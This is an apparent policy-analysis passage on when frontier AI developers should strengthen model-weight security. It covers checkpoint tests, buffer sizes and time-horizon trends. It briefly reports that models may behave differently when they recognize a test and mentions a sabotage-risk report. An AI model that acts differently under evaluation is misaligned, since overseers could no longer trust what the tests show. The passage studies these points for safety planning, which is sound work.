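A bigger gap is that the rule never applies to followers. A company a year behind the leader will have a model with much the same abilities a year later. The leader may have spent heavily to keep thieves from getting a dangerous ability, and they may then steal it from a follower with weaker security.

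METR's template for smaller developers deals with this by freezing the frontier at a date, such as early 2024. A developer takes on the heavier duties once any of its models reaches set scores, either on general tests or on inexpensive tests in dangerous fields. Special training on chemical or biological data also triggers these duties, which covers narrow models that a general ranking would miss. Rivals' progress doesn't change the threshold, and developers behind the frontier eventually reach it. But a frozen frontier is an absolute score, and it becomes outdated just as a compute threshold does. DeepSeek's free models passed the early 2024 frontier long ago.

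Some capability thresholds have a similar problem. Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which seems to leave out help that people could get elsewhere. Each new public model could then make the threshold harder for the next model to reach. Three other developers have fixed baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 for its threshold on new kinds of weapons.

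### Four triggers on one run

Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, including 6 × 10^25 for pretraining. Its methods make each pretraining operation ten times as effective as an older reference method would. It expects the finished model to score 160 on a general index, where the best public model scores 162. On a test of hacking skill, it expects a score of 55% with a standard error of 20 points, which gives a 40% chance of reaching 60%. The table shows what each kind of trigger would require before the run, using a plausible threshold for each.

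The triggers give different results, and the developer can use them for different decisions. The frontier-relative trigger suits security measures that take a long time to put in place, because its result is available early and a mistake mostly costs money. The hacking test is better for deciding how much protection the finished model needs. A small compute figure shouldn't override either of them.

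| Trigger and line | Stronger security before this run? | Is the value known in advance? | Can outsiders check it? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute: 10^26 FLOP | No, the plan is 9 × 10^25 | Yes, from the plan | Largely, from chips and electricity | Better methods, and abilities that take little compute to add |
| Effective compute: 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the older method | Yes, pretraining alone is worth 6 × 10^26 | Roughly, though a small error in forecast loss can double or halve it | Only with the company's scaling curve, test text and base model | Reinforcement learning, if the company measures by loss |
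| Frontier-relative: within 5 points of the best public model | Yes, the forecast is 2 points behind | Roughly, but a rival's release can change it during the run | Partly, since anyone can test released models but not secret ones | Dangerous models behind the frontier, and any need for more than the best available protection |
| Capability: 60% on the hacking test | Not if the rule needs a measured result or better-than-even odds; yes if it applies until the developer can rule the ability out | No, only as a probability | Only with access to the model, and to the forecasts if the rule relies on them | Abilities without a threshold, and those that later training adds |

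## What can tests on unfinished models show?

Each checkpoint from a training run is a working model that staff can test for dangerous abilities, often months before release. These tests give more direct evidence than a forecast, but the weights already exist by the time staff can run them. Belfield notes that at a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models during training as well as before it, where appropriate.

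### From a checkpoint to a prediction

The developer copies a checkpoint from the run while training continues. The copy is a base model that may not follow instructions or use tools, so staff usually fine-tune it briefly on a fixed set of examples. They then test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a practice network. To interpret the score, they compare it with that of an earlier model at the same stage of training, after the same fine-tuning. They estimate the new model's final score from how much the earlier model improved after that stage.

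Suppose the previous model scored 20% on a hacking test halfway through pretraining and 35% when finished, and the new one scores 30% at the halfway point. The new model will finish at 45% if it gains the same 15 points, or at 52.5% if it improves in the same proportion. Only the second estimate crosses a 50% threshold, and one earlier model isn't enough to tell which estimate is right.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes fine-tuning successive checkpoints on the same examples and giving them the same tests. Between the end of general pretraining and the end of "mid-training", a later stage that concentrates on particular skills, the score on a set of maths problems rose from 36% to 74%. Scores on individual tests did not rise at every checkpoint. The last checkpoint also had three passes over the fine-tuning examples instead of two,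 which may account for part of the final gain. A security team needs to fine-tune every checkpoint the same way, or it can't tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning to look further ahead

Fine-tuning can also hint at abilities a model does not yet show. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* whether models that still do no better than chance on a task can be used to predict when stronger ones will succeed. They tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on exam questions (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and grammar (CoLA). The two larger models learned to do all four by the end of training, while the smallest stayed at or near chance.

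When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on a task, the ability appeared at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in weaker models. More examples moved that point further. They described the relation with the formula

loss at which the ability appears = *k*(log *n*)^*a* + *C*

where *n* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, *a* and *C* are constants. They fitted the constants to checkpoints of the smallest model, each fine-tuned on different amounts of data. Then they set *n* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability really appeared in the larger models.

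They repeated the fit without the strongest checkpoints to find out how early the method would have worked. The table shows how many times more compute the first successful models used than the best model in the fit. The last column converts this ratio into a day of a 100-day run that uses compute at a steady rate, assuming the ability appears on the last day and the same ratios hold within one run.

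| Test | How far ahead the method predicted | Earliest warning in a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the compute | Day 23 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | Day 26 |
| CoLA | 2.3 times | Day 43 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | Day 53 |

A warning on day 23 would be valuable, but the standard for success was loose. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, using ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by only about 0.07, so a prediction at that scale could be wrong by more than a factor of ten in compute and still fall within 0.1 of the actual loss.

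Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming test, on which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost nothing. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against. They also suspect that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. The method also needs examples of the task, often a few hundred, which a company can produce fairly easily for hacking but might not want to write for biological weapons.

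### Testing base models as agents

Two groups published ways of judging a base model's potential as an agent in October 2026. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, start from the record of a strong agent's successful software repair. They replay the record, running the software's tests after each change, to find the first step that solves the problem. Then they place the base model just before that step and measure the probability it assigns to the successful action, whether it can pick that action out of four, and whether any of several attempts it makes itself succeeds.

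They tried this on ten base models that have finished versions, and compared the ranking of the base models with that of the finished ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation. With records from two benchmarks, their three measures had correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 with the finished models' results on SWE-bench Verified. HumanEval, the programming test in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, had a correlation of −0.39, so the base models that did better on it tended to become worse agents.

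This method helps a company choose which base model to develop further, but it is less suited to setting security requirements. It predicts only how the models will rank, and checking a model against a capability threshold requires a score. It also requires a record of some agent succeeding at the task, which may not exist for the abilities that worry a frontier developer most.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, had base models do the whole task without fine-tuning. They presented the agent's work as a text log, began it with three steps from another model, and let the base model continue. The borrowed steps helped somewhat with finding the relevant files but did not contain the solution. With this setup, the base model Qwen3.5-35B solved 34% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt. Yu and colleagues, who also used that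 model, report that untuned base models score near zero in an ordinary agent setup.

The format of the log alone made a large difference. On a sample of 100 tasks, the same Qwen weights solved 4% when the log was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it was in a looser mix of headings and tags. A tester who tried only JSON would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

Qin and colleagues then tested nine checkpoints from one of their own runs. At the end of the second of five stages, the model solved 10% of tasks. In the third stage, they added records of agents at work and trained on longer texts, and the score rose to 27%, then to 31% by the end of the run. The score had risen only 0.7 points in the last third of the second stage, so anyone extending that trend would not have predicted the jump. But the developers knew what data was coming, and with an earlier model trained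 on similar data, they could have expected a jump like this.

The measured improvement also depended on the choice of tests. Over the last third of the third stage, the agent score rose by 4.4 points, while the average on the company's usual exams rose by 0.09.

Even a well-elicited base model can be a poor guide to the finished one. Qwen3.5-35B rose from 34% to 49% after full post-training, while MiMo-V2.5 rose from 38% to 74%, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between the base models grew to 25 points. Qin and colleagues used a different setup for the finished models, which may explain some of the difference.

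Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler test for written answers in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*. They show a base model a good answer and one that breaks some of the criteria for a good answer, and check which the model rates as more probable. Results across medicine, law and finance, instruction-following and creative writing had a correlation above 0.9 with the finished models' performance. Scores on exams such as MMLU were only weakly related to later performance on medical questions. A security team could adapt this test to biology, where a thief may want the model mainly for its advice.

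A high correlation doesn't prove that a test measures what it is supposed to. *APTBench* (2025) turned agents' records into questions for base models and also found a strong correlation with later SWE-bench scores. Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of its software questions and found that the official answer to 43% of them was wrong or not the only right one. Such a test may still rank today's models correctly, but a developer has less reason to trust it on a new kind of model.

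### Can a developer count on the same timing?

A developer that compares a checkpoint with an earlier model assumes that abilities appear at about the same point in each run. This is generally true, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, but some runs differ substantially. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared sets of ten small models that differed only in their random starting point. The same ability could appear at different times, and at the smallest sizes some of the ten never learned it. Larger models learned more reliably and, on average, earlier. Nobody can afford ten frontier runs to measure how much the timing varies, so the developer doesn't know whether its one earlier model was typical.

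Signs inside the network might give a warning that depends less on timing. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied how small models learn to copy repeated sequences and looked for an internal component that this skill needs. In OLMo-1, an open model, the component had formed by 8 billion training tokens and the skill had appeared by 12 billion. In its successor, OLMo-2, the figures were 1 billion and 21 billion, but no public checkpoint exists between them, so the actual gap could be much shorter. The approach also requires knowing which components an ability depends on, which is much harder to work out for hacking than for copying.

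### Snapshots in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes tests on six versions of the model, which the company calls snapshots. They were an early version with minimal fine-tuning, two versions that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, two release candidates, and the final model. Testing early gave staff time to adapt their tests to the model's new ability to reason at length before answering.

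Some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic therefore gave its decision-makers the highest score that any version had achieved. This is also the right approach for security, because a thief could steal any version. The company did not repeat its trials with human participants on the final model, but it did check that the model's automated scores were in the same range as those of the snapshot the participants had used.

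System cards rarely show how scores changed during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results from the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. External testers had access to different versions, including ones without training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic may have good records of how well early scores predict final ones, but others can't use them to judge their own checkpoint tests.

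### What the EU Code requires during development

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, has companies test their models repeatedly during development. Each company chooses and justifies its own trigger points for light tests, such as automated ones. It can base these points on time, training compute, stage of development or other criteria, and the Code does not set a minimum frequency. If the results are worrying, the company has to widen its assessment. At a minimum, it must carry out a full assessment before it puts the model on the European market.

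Under the Code, a company may continue development only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it can foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, it has to act before going further. It must also estimate, as a range of dates or a probability distribution, when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have already reached. This estimate may be the most useful part of the Code for a security team, because the company makes it before such a model exists.

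The security rules are less clear about timing. A company has to choose which attackers to defend against based on its models' current and expected abilities, but it can introduce the measures in stages as those abilities grow. That is reasonable for quick measures but risky for ones that take years to put in place. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are free to download. Read literally, this could exempt a frontier model's early checkpoints but not those produced after the model overtakes the best open one partway through the run.

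### Results that come late or settle nothing

Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is an appropriate time for most full tests. Suppose a developer copies a checkpoint on day 25 of a 100-day run and tests it for four weeks. When the results arrive on day 53, the model in training has had more than twice as much compute as the tested checkpoint. A four-week test that starts after day 72 ends after the run does. The developer could pause training during the test, but unless it found other work for the chips, leaving 29,000 of them idle for four weeks would cost about $39 million at $2 per chip-hour.

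Light tests are much faster, and the Code exempts them from its standards for rigour and elicitation. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* argues that finding out what a model can do now takes a lot of time and computation. So the quick tests that fit into a run are the most likely to miss a capability. A developer can allow for this by setting low alert levels, as Google DeepMind does, and starting a full test as soon as a checkpoint reaches one.

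Some tests become too easy. If the last three checkpoints all get nearly full marks, the developer has no trend to extend and can't tell whether the model is just above the threshold or far beyond it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range for a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because models seemed to have reached the test's maximum score and partly because the targets were simulated people. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, though Anthropic reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5, which could largely tell tests from real use.

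### What can still change after an alarm

Suppose the developer tests a checkpoint from day 50 and learns on day 78 that the model has an ability calling for much stronger security, which takes eighteen months to build. An intruder could have copied that checkpoint at any time during those four weeks, and later checkpoints are probably more capable. If building starts on day 78, the day 50 weights will have been underprotected for about nineteen months when the new security is ready. The model may also have had the dangerous ability before day 50. A faster or more accurate test would shorten the four-week delay, but the security would still take eighteen months to build.

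The developer can still restrict access within days by cutting the number of employees and software agents that can read the weights, and by keeping the model out of general use inside the company. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and a company can still delay that use if tests on a checkpoint give worrying results.

The company can also reduce the number of copies of the weights. The EU Code calls for a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and for alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. Staff can use the register to find old checkpoints and delete all but those they need to restart the run. Testing creates more copies, and these may be the most attractive to steal because they have already been fine-tuned to follow instructions and may not have been trained to refuse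 harmful ones.

If the pretraining cluster can't provide the necessary protection, the developer can move the base model to a smaller, better-protected site for post-training and delete the copies left on the cluster. Brief fine-tuning would fit on a small site, but reinforcement learning at the scale frontier companies now use might not. The site also has to exist already, so the developer needs to have arranged for it long before the test.

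Stopping the run would avoid creating stronger weights, but the weights already saved would be as exposed as before. A developer could instead continue the run and leave out later training that would add the dangerous ability, though this does little against a thief who can do that training.

The results can have more influence on security for the next model. After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic kept it under its existing safeguards but reported a "substantial probability" that the next model would need ASL-3. The company was already working on the ASL-3 safeguards and applied them to Claude Opus 4 about three months later. For measures that take eighteen months to put in place, the warning would have to come from a model several releases earlier.

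## How large should the buffer be?

To get a warning several releases early, a developer has to set its trigger well below the ability it is worried about. The buffer is the distance between the two. It can be measured as a ratio of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), a number of points on a test, or a length of time. A developer can convert between these measures if it knows how fast its models are improving, but that is hard to know.

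### What the buffer has to cover

Suppose a company tests its models every six months. A model that scores just under the trigger in one round can improve for six months before the next. The tests and the decision then take about a month, the time Anthropic aimed for in the May 2025 version of its policy. The company orders the new protection only after that, and it takes eighteen months to build. A thief could also improve the weights after stealing them, and the company's measurements may be wrong.

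Each of these allowances can be stated as a multiple of effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, *t* months of progress multiply it by 9^(*t*/12). The table uses a factor of 5 for a thief's later training, since most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave a larger gain than that. It uses a factor of 2 for measurement error, since an error of 0.02 in the loss can change the estimate of effective compute by that much.

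| What the buffer covers | Months of progress | Factor in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Growth until the next assessment | 6 | 3 |
| Testing and deciding | 1 | 1.2 |
| Building the protection | 18 | 27 |
| Later training by a thief | 9 | 5 |
| Measurement error | 4 | 2 |
| All of them together | 38 | about 970 |

The total buffer comes from adding the months and multiplying the factors. It is close to a worst case because it assumes that the model only just missed the trigger and that measurement error hid some of its ability. It is far larger than any buffer a developer has published.

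Building the protection takes almost half of the 38 months. If the company had already done the slow construction and could finish the rest in six months, which is the SL5 task force's goal, the factor would fall from 970 to about 108. Better testing would save less time, since monthly assessments would take five months off the total and perfect measurements four.

### Anthropic's factor of six

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, combined its fourfold testing interval with a sixfold buffer. A model just below the trigger at one test could grow fourfold before the next, which left a factor of 1.5 for everything else. At ninefold growth a year, that margin is used up in about two months.

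In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It saw minimal risk in this while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

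Two other admissions in that entry affect the buffer. Some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts, so the scores may have understated how close the models were to the thresholds, though Anthropic thought the risk of a large error was low. One round of tests had finished three days late, and to avoid rushed work, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but at ninefold growth a year it also raised the possible growth between rounds from a factor of 1.7 to 3.

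By May 2025 the policy required an argument instead of a fixed factor. Staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" later training. They also had to forecast informally how much the test results would improve before the next round. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it left headroom in case someone stole the model in the following months and improved it, but conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

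"Widely accessible" meant techniques available to a moderately resourced group, without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. This definition leaves out what a state could do with the chips and engineers for large-scale reinforcement learning. That was consistent with the rest of the policy, because the ASL-3 security standard did not aim to stop states that specifically targeted the company. A developer deciding whether it needs SL4 has to allow for what such a state could do.

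### How long a fixed factor lasts

A buffer of *B* lasts 12 × ln *B* / ln *g* months if effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. With *B* = 6 and *g* = 9, the buffer lasts 9.8 months. At double the normal rate, or 81-fold growth a year, it lasts 4.9 months.

The formula also gives the buffer needed for a chosen lead time. A lead time of eighteen months requires a buffer of 9^1.5, or 27, at the normal rate of progress, and 81^1.5, or 729, at double that rate. Doubling the rate therefore squares the buffer needed for a fixed lead time, although it halves how long a fixed buffer lasts.

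Nobody knows the current pace precisely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), reports that METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about double, but that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

| Pace of progress | Growth in effective compute per year | How long a sixfold buffer lasts | Buffer needed for 18 months |
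|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 9.8 months | 27 |
| 1.3 times normal | 17-fold | 7.5 months | 73 |
| Double | 81-fold | 4.9 months | 729 |
| 3 times normal | 729-fold | 3.3 months | about 20,000 |

The ninefold baseline is only an illustration, and Anthropic does not present it as a measurement of its own progress. But the same problem would arise with any baseline. The plausible range for the pace, from 1.3 to 3, produces a buffer anywhere from 73 to 20,000. A developer can't set a useful ratio of effective compute eighteen months ahead with that much uncertainty.

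Forecasts of the pace have also quickly proved wrong. Less than three months before METR's estimate, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues now take METR's estimate to imply a speed-up of about that size. The pace may rise again. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

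### The same sum with time horizons

METR's time horizon is a more concrete measure of progress than effective compute. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR has skilled people attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

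In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that pace, the horizon would double five times in 18 months, increasing by a factor of 32. If the trend holds, it will reach 864 hours by mid-2028, or about five months of full-time work.

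A security planner can also work backwards. If a 27-hour horizon called for protection that takes eighteen months to build, the developer should have started building it when the horizon was 27/32 hours, or about 51 minutes. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, when METR first published the measure, and few people would have ordered a secure building on that basis.

The estimated doubling time has also changed. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023, which imply growth by factors of 7 and 18 over eighteen months. METR's earlier estimate for the period since 2023, based on a smaller set of tasks, was 165 days, which implies a factor of 10. A developer that chose a tenfold buffer on that basis to last eighteen months would use it up in twelve months at the current pace.

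### How far to trust the horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and agents do worse on messier work. The human times are for capable people new to the problem, so a professional who knows the code would often be faster. A horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

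The measurements are least certain for the strongest models, where a security planner most needs them. METR's task set in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said its uncertainty intervals often extended a factor of two in both directions, and found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered its recent 50% horizon estimates by up to 35%. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours on that task set were unreliable.

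*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast made in January, when the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March the forecast seemed much too low. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to about thirteen months of progress at the current pace. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, although the two figures are based on different tasks.

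The time horizon's growth rate is easier to estimate than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals a little over four months of progress. The reanalysis did not test whether METR's more skilled testers attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

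Equal increases in the ratio are also not always equally difficult for a model to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a developer feared a 5-hour horizon and set its trigger 32 times lower, at about 9 minutes, the trigger would fall within the range where difficulty hardly rises. A small improvement could take a model through most of that range, so the first doublings would give little warning.

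The writer Ramez Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right about the growth, a 32-fold buffer is too large for abilities that resemble everyday research. But much of hacking is closer to METR's tasks, because an attacker can usually tell whether a step has worked, so the faster trend is the safer assumption for hacking.

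### Alerts below the threshold

Google DeepMind builds a buffer into its tests by setting an alert threshold far enough below the critical level that a model under the threshold should not reach that level before the next round of testing. Reaching the threshold triggers closer assessment and preparation, even if the company hasn't concluded that the model is already dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with hacking but not the critical level. Google DeepMind began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

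Suppose the critical level is 60% on a hacking test and scores rise by 2 points a month. If the developer tests every six months, the alert should be set at 48%. If the alert must also allow eighteen months for building security measures, it has to be set at 12%, low enough that a few lucky successes could trigger it. If scores rise by 3 points a month, it would have to be below zero. A test hard enough to detect a dangerous ability can't also provide two years' warning of it, so the developer needs an easier test for that.

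Anthropic's 2025 policy had a test of this kind for AI research. Staff watched for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would start testing for the actual thresholds, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place by then.

METR's horizons give a rough idea of how much notice that provided. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, in the middle of the range. In the same model's system card, Anthropic was already finding it harder to rule out the next threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The early warning may have come hardly any earlier than the doubt about the threshold itself. For dramatic acceleration of AI research, the notice was about a year, since Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had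 met its current version of that threshold. A year is useful, but it is less than the eighteen months in these examples. (Anthropic's own tests may have put the two-to-eight-hour mark somewhat earlier.)

### When a developer can't rule an ability out

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic expected that it could be doing this for a substantial period, with models that it could not show were either close to the threshold or far enough below it. It did this when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, but it treated the agent as "High" in biology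 and turned on the corresponding safeguards.

Under this rule, nobody has to choose the size of the buffer, because it depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose the threshold is 60% on a test and "ruled out" means a chance of less than 5% that the true ability is above it. If errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 10 points, the stronger requirement applies from a score of about 44%. With a standard error of 20 points, it applies from about 27%. How small the chance should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The rule also gives a company that wants to delay the expense a useful incentive to improve its tests.

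The incentive is weaker if the company can use its own judgement to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It didn't rely on them alone, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. The decision made little difference to the security of the weights, because the threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already introduced for Opus 4. If the threshold had required SL4, the company would have had a strong financial reason to trust its own subjective assessment.

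The rule is also incomplete as a buffer because it covers only doubt about the model that staff have just tested. Staff may clear that model today and be unable to clear its successor in six months. To cover the time it takes to prepare the protection, a developer has to apply the rule to a forecast of the models it will have when the protection could be ready.

### Too wide or too narrow

A buffer of 970 would include every model that a frontier company has trained in about three years, so it could not help decide which runs need more protection. Staff may also stop taking a trigger seriously if every run sets it off.

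A narrow buffer can run out before anyone acts on it. If assessments happen every six months and testing takes a month, a sixfold buffer leaves less than three months at the normal pace to build the protection. At double that pace, the buffer runs out before the next assessment begins.

Much of this conflict disappears if each protective measure has its own buffer. Staff can cut the number of people with access to the weights in about a week, so that measure needs a buffer only slightly larger than the gap between tests, and testing more often shrinks it a great deal. A secure building needs the wide buffer. That buffer can't distinguish one run from the next, but this matters little because the company will use the building for many runs. It still separates frontier companies from small ones whose models are years behind. For automated AI research, Anthropic's current policy similarly suggests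 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

Faster progress is harder to deal with. A developer can define the buffer as a length of time and recalculate the trigger at each assessment from the latest pace. If models start improving faster, an eighteen-month buffer then stays eighteen months long, and the trigger moves down to a weaker model. But the recalculation comes too late if the pace changes after construction has begun. Suppose the time horizon doubles in 3.6 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In eighteen months, the horizon then doubles about 6.6 times instead of five and grows by a factor of 96 instead of 32. To allow for that, a developer planning from the current pace would have to start almost six months earlier.

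The company may also already have a model above the recalculated trigger. On METR's trend, any developer that needs eighteen months to prepare for a 100-hour horizon would have a trigger of about 3 hours, which public models passed in 2025. Such a developer should already be preparing, and calculating the buffer more precisely would not help it.

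## Why is weight security set for a whole organization and not for a single run?

A developer makes most of its security decisions for the whole company because most of the things that protect a model can serve many training runs. Several runs can share a secure building, employees usually sign in to every project through the same login system, and the same administrators look after the machines. A developer can decide separately who may read a particular model's weights, but it would struggle to give each run its own login system, administrators and suppliers.

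### One model's path through a company

RAND's 2024 report on model weights covered five environments, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list as training, research, internal deployment, public deployment and deployment on customers' premises. The table shows one model moving through them, though the details vary by company.

| Where the weights are | Why they are there | What the model typically shares with others |
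|---|---|---|
| Training cluster and its storage | The training software saves checkpoints | Chips, network, storage, and the administrators who maintain them |
| Research machines | Staff fine-tune and test copies | Researchers' accounts and code libraries |
| Internal servers | Employees and software agents use the model | The company's login system and coding tools |
| Public servers, often in a partner's cloud | Customers send requests | The cloud company's buildings, staff and management software |
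| Customers' premises | Some customers run their own copy | The customer's network and staff |

Copies of the weights are stored in different places but depend on many of the same people and programs. If a storage administrator can read every model on the system, so can an intruder who steals that person's password. Malicious code in a shared library can reach every run that uses it. Leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code to protect, according to a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

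Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could carry out some attacks, such as using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff or tampering with outside software. None of these attacks has to start with a particular model.

Contractors give attackers more ways to get in. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. The contractor's access was enough to get around a restriction on that one model, although using a model is not the same as copying its weights.

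### The weakest shared part

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a thief steals a model through the company's shared systems, and an independent 10% chance of theft through the model's own servers. The chance of losing the model that year is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If the company rebuilds those servers and cuts their risk to 1%, the total falls to about 11%, and no further spending on them can bring it below 10%. Cutting the shared risk to 1% as well brings the total to about 2% and also protects the company's other models. Rebuilding the servers alone may achieve even less in practice, because attackers who find one route closed can try the other.

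A harmless model can also put a dangerous one at risk. If both models' servers accept the same administrator passwords, an intruder can steal a password from the less protected server and use it on the other.

The shared parts therefore have to be good enough for the most dangerous model that depends on them. Because some of them take a long time to build, the developer has to consider models it has not trained yet. Suppose a new building takes 18 months, and the developer will next review its plans in a year. A building ordered at that review would be ready in month 30, so one ordered today has to suit the most dangerous model the developer will have between months 18 and 30.

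Suppose the company plans four models for that year and gives them a 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% chance of needing SL4. If each model is at least as capable as the one before, the company's chance of needing SL4 is 50%, the same as the last model's. If the four chances were independent, it would be 72%. A planner who considered only the next run would see a 5% chance and might order nothing. Planning for the whole company is also easier in one respect, because the planner doesn't need to know which run will cross the threshold.

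### Controls that take years

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft of their SL5 standard, which focuses on these slow controls, as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls.

The buildings are the most visible example. Everything on the SL5 network must be inside a "Red Zone", an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, radio shielding and no wireless devices. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. These rules also apply to offices where researchers use the network, so a developer can't meet them by rebuilding one data center. Builders should include the shielding from the start as far as possible.

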